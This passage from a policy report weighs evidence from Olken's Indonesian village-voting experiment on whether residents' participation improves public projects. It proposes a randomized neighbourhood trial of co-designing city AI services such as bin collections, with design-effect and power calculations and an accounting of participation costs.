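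Voting hardly changed the types of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. But the experiment included so few villages that it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Voting did move the women's projects towards poorer hamlets. Oddly, it also moved the types of women's project closer to what village leaders preferred, though that evidence is weaker. Poor women may have had more power in the vote than in the earlier meetings that drew up the list of projects.

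Villagers were much more satisfied after a vote:

| What villagers said | Increase after a vote |
|---|---|
| The project matched their wishes | 21 percentage points |
| They would benefit from it | 18 percentage points |
| They would use it | 10 percentage points |
| They were satisfied with the programme | 13 percentage points |

They were also 17 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute to building the project, mostly with labour. To check whether they were happier simply because they had got better projects, Olken allowed for the type of project, its location and whether it matched the villager's own preference. The increase in satisfaction remained. Satisfaction with the women's projects rose only among women, who were the only people to vote on them. This is strong evidence that taking part in the decision raised satisfaction.

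The study is weaker evidence that the satisfaction would last, because the researchers interviewed villagers before construction began. Only 12 of the 49 general projects later received money.

### From village roads to algorithms

The experiment compared two kinds of participation, so it can't show what would have happened if officials had chosen the projects alone. It also tested a vote on a finished list, while co-design lets residents help write the list. If the invented city's developers drew up three truck rounds and asked residents to vote, the Indonesian result suggests that residents would like the winner more, even if the developers would have chosen the same one. It gives little evidence about whether a workshop would have found a better fourth round.

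Roads are easier to judge than algorithms. A villager knows that a road two kilometres away is of little use, but a bus passenger can't see how much weight a program gives to long waits. People may therefore approve of an algorithm they voted for without realising that it serves them badly. The villages had also emerged from authoritarian rule only seven years earlier, so a vote on a road may mean more there than another online poll does in Montreal.

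The effect on satisfaction is still the result most likely to carry over, since it appeared across several questions and held up in Olken's checks. Cities have good reason to value it, because people who consider a decision fair may be more willing to accept it. But greater satisfaction is not evidence that residents improved the system.

### A trial that would answer the question

A city could find out whether co-design improves an AI system by assigning neighbourhoods to it at random. For the extra bin collections, the trial could work like this:

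1. The city picks 20 neighbourhoods that aren't next to each other and pairs those with similar overflow rates and incomes.
2. A coin toss in each pair decides which neighbourhood gets co-design. City staff design the service for the other one in the usual way.
3. Every neighbourhood gets the same number of extra collections, the same modelling software and the same launch date. Residents in the co-design group can change the problem, the data or the objective, or drop the model and ask for bigger bins.
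4. The city gives each ordinary neighbourhood as much money as the workshops cost, which staff can spend on inspections or more collections.
5. For a year, inspectors who don't know which neighbourhoods are which count overflows on randomly chosen streets.
6. At the end, interviewers question 50 randomly chosen households in each neighbourhood, most of whom will never have attended a workshop.

The money in step 4 matters because the main alternative to participation is spending the same sum on something else. Without it, a good result might show only that neighbourhoods do better with an extra $18,000, the earlier estimate of the cost of three meetings of 40 residents. The inspectors measure how well the service works and whether the gap between streets has narrowed, and the interviews measure acceptance. To measure learning, the city could choose workshop participants by lot from a list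 of volunteers, then give the same quiz to those chosen and those not chosen.

Amsterdam's trial of an AI-powered scanning vehicle offers a model for the workshops. According to ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development*, the city surveyed 862 people to find their main concerns, discussed trade-offs with about 40 interested respondents, and then assembled a panel of 15 that included both supporters and critics of AI. Including both would guard against filling the co-design group with enthusiasts.

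If a neighbourhood's workshops collapse because nobody comes, the city should still count it in the co-design group. Olken likewise kept three villages in their assigned groups after they switched method following the random draw. Dropping such neighbourhoods would bring back selection bias, since those that finish their workshops are probably better organised. The city should also publish its measures in advance and its results whatever they are, and keep the specification from before and after the workshops. If co-design made no difference to overflows, comparing the two versions would show whether residents' ideas had failed or the developers had ignored them.

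### Why 1,000 households count as 290

Households in one neighbourhood share a truck crew, a street market and the decisions of the same workshop, so their answers tend to be alike. Fifty answers from one neighbourhood therefore contain less information than 50 from all over the city. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of households questioned in each neighbourhood, and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between neighbourhoods. With 50 households per neighbourhood and an r of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. A sample of 1,000 households from twenty such neighbourhoods is therefore about as precise as 1,000 ÷ 3.45, or about 290, households sampled independently.

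Adding neighbourhoods helps much more than adding households:

| Neighbourhoods | Households in each | Total households | Statistical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |

With 20 neighbourhoods, the weight could never exceed 400, however many households the interviewers visited.

If about half of the households in ordinary neighbourhoods consider the service fair, a trial with a weight of 290 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. It would probably detect effects as large as the 18 and 21 points in Indonesia but could easily miss those of 10 and 13. With 40 neighbourhoods of 50 households, the detectable difference falls to about 12 points. Pairing similar neighbourhoods should lower both detectable differences somewhat. A higher r would raise them, so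 the city should estimate r from an existing survey before the trial starts.

A trial of 40 neighbourhoods would require workshops in 20 of them at once, which few cities could run. Five cities could each contribute eight neighbourhoods and randomly choose which of their own would hold workshops. Only cities willing to try co-design would join, so the results might not apply to reluctant cities. But since both groups would come from willing cities, willingness could not explain a difference between neighbourhoods with and without workshops.

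A trial like this suits services that a city can design separately for each neighbourhood, such as bin collections or the placement of air sensors. It wouldn't work for a single citywide model such as Smart Check, where the most important decision was whether to use it at all.

### What participation costs, and whom

At $18,000 per neighbourhood, workshops in ten neighbourhoods would cost $180,000, including $60,000 to pay residents for taking part. If a city asked for volunteers to save that money, residents would still spend the same 2,400 hours, but they would bear the cost instead of the city. The cost would be highest for people who lose wages or pay a babysitter in order to attend. Some of them would stay away, and people with free evenings would decide the design.

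In the Indonesian villages, attending a meeting took about three hours and voting about ten minutes, according to Olken. Forty-eight people at a meeting therefore spent about 144 hours in total, and 807 voters spent about 135, so voting spread a similar amount of time across far more people. The short time needed may be why so many people voted, but ten minutes isn't long enough to discover that the officials have misunderstood the problem.

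Workshops that delay a useful service also harm residents who didn't take part. If the truck's round would prevent 20 overflows a week and co-design postpones it by three months, the neighbourhood has about 260 more overflows. If the co-designed round then prevents five more a week than the ordinary one would have, it takes a year to make up for the delay. The trial would not measure this harm because every neighbourhood starts on the same date, so the city should record how long the workshops take and count the delay as a drawback of co-design.

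Community organisations carry a less visible burden when every department asks the same few groups to find participants. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence Citizen Participation* (2026) lists participation fatigue, limited resources and poor accessibility as persistent problems. The foundation expects AI to help with these, for instance by making good discussions possible on a larger scale, but also warns of digital exclusion and declining trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025) reports an "AI penalty" in public attitudes to discussions that use AI, so AI moderators might keep some people away. A city could limit the fatigue by paying the organisations for recruitment and by holding one series of workshops on bins, buses and air quality instead of three.
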